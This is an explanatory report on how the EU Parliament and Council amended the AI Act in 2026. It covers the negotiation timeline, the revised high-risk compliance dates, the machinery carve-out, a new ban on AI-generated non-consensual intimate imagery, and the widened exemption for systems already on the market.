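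Better data could settle several of these questions. The EU database will show how many providers register systems they consider exempt, and that number can be compared with the Commission's figure of 1,485. The literacy duty already applied before the change, so a survey could compare what companies spent on training under the old wording with what they spend now. To test the 34% figure directly, providers could report what they pay to meet the quality management rules, which have a cited standard, and the data rules, which do not. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, the last year covered by its €5 billion forecast.

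## How Parliament and Council changed the proposal, and the dates now in force

By the end of March 2026, Parliament and Council had each decided to drop the condition and keep the Commission's two final dates. They still nearly missed the 2 August deadline, mainly because they disagreed about AI in industrial products.

### From first positions to publication

The Council, in which national governments vote on EU laws, adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, according to a chronology by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties adopted theirs on 18 March. The full Parliament approved its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began a trilogue, the negotiation to agree on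 one text.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *AI Omnibus Trilogue Underway*, thought a deal was possible as early as 28 April, with formal adoption by July. But the meeting that day, the second and last scheduled, ended without an agreement. An official from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, told Reuters that "it was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament," as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

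Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) lists two main sticking points: the treatment of industrial AI and the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The Next Web (2026) reported that both institutions already supported the ban and attributed the failure to product law. The two accounts are compatible, since the institutions could agree on a ban and still disagree on its terms.

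Companies again had to take the August deadline seriously. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, asked in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* whether companies should stop planning around the expected extension. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was "very confident" that the next meeting, on 6 May, would produce a deal.

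The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The Council of the European Union's information note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the date as 6 May, presumably because the meeting began that day. The member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May.

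On 16 June the European Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen from 89% of voting members in March to 65%, almost entirely because more of them abstained. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

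### What would have happened after 2 August

On 30 June, a day after the Council's vote, *The Digital AI Omnibus* (Angene, 2026) still warned that the original high-risk duties would apply as written unless the change was formally adopted before 2 August. The warning made sense because the old dates remained law until the regulation entered into force.

EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication unless they set another date. This law was published on 24 July, so it would have entered into force on 13 August. Parliament and Council instead chose the third day after publication, citing urgency in recital 46.

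If Parliament and Council had missed the deadline, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun on 2 August, before the Commission had cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. A company launching CV-sorting software that week would have needed a completed conformity assessment. The duties for Annex I systems would not have begun until August 2027. A later regulation could still have postponed the Annex III duties, but for days or weeks companies would have been subject to rules that many had not prepared for.

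### The three starting positions and the result

*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a 228-page negotiating document dated 8 May, sets the Commission's proposal, the Parliament and Council mandates, and the draft agreement side by side. The table shows the main differences in timing and scope.

| Issue | Commission | Parliament | Council | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
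| Start of high-risk duties | After a Commission decision, or on the final dates | Final dates only | Final dates only | Final dates only |
| Marking of AI-generated content by existing systems | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | Yes, with no separate start date | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
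| Product laws to take over the AI requirements | None | All twelve in Section A of Annex I | None | Machinery only |
| Commission guidance on monitoring systems after sale | No date | By 2 February 2027 | No date | By 2 September 2027 |

Parliament wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a reprint of Parliament's March press release. The Council made the same change and added that countries might interpret and apply the rules differently if guidance and standards did not arrive in time. The two mandates already matched on fixed dates, so neither side had to concede anything to get them.

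Little remains of the condition. Under recital 40 of the adopted regulation, the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are in place "in due time". That wording came from Parliament. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create a duty, and the high-risk rules will start on the fixed dates even if the Commission is late.

Parliament also secured an exception to the delay for Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification. The proposal would have postponed this duty along with the companies' duties, although companies need the guidelines before their own duties apply.

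The two earlier dates are closer to Parliament's position than to the Council's. The marking date is one month later than Parliament wanted and two months earlier than the Council wanted, and the ban also starts two months before the Council's date. The outcome on product law is closer to the Council's position, since eleven of the twelve laws Parliament wanted to move stay where they were.

### Machinery and other products

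Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A must follow the Act's high-risk requirements directly, as well as the product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B, which includes civil aviation, and the EU is to write matching requirements into those product laws instead.

Parliament wanted to move all twelve product groups in Section A to Section B, including toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The final text moves only machinery. A manufacturer of an industrial robot with an AI safety component will therefore follow only the Machinery Regulation, instead of both that regulation and the AI Act, which may overlap.

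The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself under powers granted by a law. These rules must match the AI Act's requirements for AI systems and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the start date for other Annex I systems. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

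The weakness of this solution is that it depends on the Commission's timing. Parliament's version largely avoided this kind of dependence, which fixed dates were meant to end. For medical devices and gas appliances, for example, Parliament's text would have automatically treated the AI Act's requirements on the system as part of the product law. For machinery, the Commission has to write those requirements into the product law first. Parliament and Council then have two months to object, which either can extend by another two, so the Commission should finish by early April 2028 to be safe. If it is late, machinery will have no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk requirements beyond what is already in the Machinery Regulation.

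For the other eleven product laws, the negotiators agreed on more limited relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as a particular AI Act duty, and it can then limit that duty. For instance, if the law on medical devices already required an equivalent risk management process, the manufacturer might not have to follow all of Article 9. The relief must not reduce overall protection. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that the Commission's acts are due a year before the machinery rules. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act's paperwork with that of product laws.

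The narrower definition of "safety component" may matter more to some manufacturers than either change. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens waits for a lift would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would still be covered.

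### The new ban

The Commission's proposal contained no new prohibitions. According to The Next Web, the ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images followed the controversy in late 2025 over the ability of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to "undress" people in photos. Member states' written comments, published by the Council of the EU, mention a Spanish proposal for a new prohibited practice, apparently this one. Belgium supported the Spanish proposal's aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the law.

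The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules by putting a system on the market in either of two cases:

- The system is intended to produce such material.
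- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

An app sold for undressing people in photos without their consent is therefore illegal whatever filters it has. A general image generator is legal if its safeguards work reasonably well. A single successful bypass would not by itself put the provider in breach, but ignoring reports of a widely used one probably would. The law firm Linklaters, in *Omnibus agreement*, expects providers to comply mainly by blocking certain prompts. The regulation lists other options, including cleaning the training data, filtering the output and detecting abuse.

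People and organisations that use AI professionally break the ban only if they set out to create the prohibited material. Editing an existing intimate image does not break the ban if the edit neither makes the image more revealing nor changes the sexual activity shown.

The second case is more important because it covers general-purpose image and video generators as well as specialised apps. It is also harder to enforce, because the meaning of "adequate" depends on the state of the art, which changes quickly, and because providers of openly released models may have little control over what users do after downloading them. Under the regulation, the corrections that providers can reasonably be expected to make depend partly on how the model was released. This is fair to open-source developers but gives victims less protection against modified copies.

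### The dates now in force

| Rules | Original date | Proposed date | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
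| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Only providers of systems already on the market got the extra four months. Providers of newer systems have had to comply since launch.

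Several other important duties kept their original dates:

- The Act's first bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025.
- Companies have had an AI literacy duty since the same day, now in its weaker form.
- Providers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025.
- Since 2 August 2026, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

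An employer can therefore wait until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for its CV-sorting software, but the transparency rules already apply to a chatbot that answers applicants' questions.

The deadline for each member state to open at least one regulatory sandbox is also now 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required.

### Systems already on the market

Moving a start date also changes which systems the high-risk rules will ever cover. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system on the market before the start date for its category is exempt until its design changes significantly.

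A company that first sells a hiring system to private employers in November 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk requirements on 2 December or later, as long as the design stays essentially the same. The exemption covers the type and model, so the company can sell new copies in 2029 without a conformity assessment. A competitor that launches a similar product in January 2028 must comply from the first sale.

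The original Act would have fully covered the November 2027 system, because the cut-off was 2 August 2026. The new cut-off for Annex III systems is sixteen months later, so any system launched in those months can also be exempt. The original Act used 2 August 2026 for Annex I systems too, although their duties began a year later. The new text ties their cut-off to the date their duties start, now 2 August 2028, which is two years later than the original cut-off.

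The number of exempt products could grow by more than the usual number of launches in that period. A single sale before the deadline exempts a whole product line, which gives providers a reason to release products early and then avoid major changes. How much this matters depends on what authorities treat as a significant change. Fixing an error in the user interface would hardly count, but replacing the model that ranks applicants probably would. Many AI products change that much within a few years, so the exemption may end fairly quickly for software that providers keep improving. It would last longest for products that stay the same for years, which could include some that most need checking.

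Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. If the hiring system from November 2027 were intended for government ministries, its provider and deployers would have about two years and eight months to meet the requirements. Parliament and Council did not change this date, so in the public sector the postponement delays protection rather than permanently removing it.

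The EU's data protection authorities had warned about this effect in January. The legislators could have limited it by keeping the old cut-off date while postponing the duties, or by giving all existing high-risk systems a final deadline, as they did for public authorities and for generative systems that must mark their output. The larger exemption may harm the people these systems assess more than the delay itself does.

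### Reactions to the deal

Reuters said the May agreement watered down the AI Act and reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". Linklaters instead complained that the negotiators had watered down the Commission's simplifications, which it considered modest to begin with. It still welcomed the delay and the change for machinery.

Both descriptions are partly right. Companies got the longest postponement the Commission had proposed, with no possibility of an earlier start. They got less relief from permanent duties, because Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement and a form of the literacy duty. But "caving in to Big Tech" describes the result poorly, because the machinery change mainly helps industrial manufacturers and the new ban adds duties for the large companies that offer image generators.

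AlgorithmWatch's warning about second chances to weaken a law is harder to dismiss. The adopted regulation gives the Commission no power to move the high-risk dates again, so another postponement would need a new law. The adopted regulation took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, even with a tight deadline and broad agreement on the dates. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a further delay for Annex III systems by late March 2027 for it to take effect in time for the current deadline.
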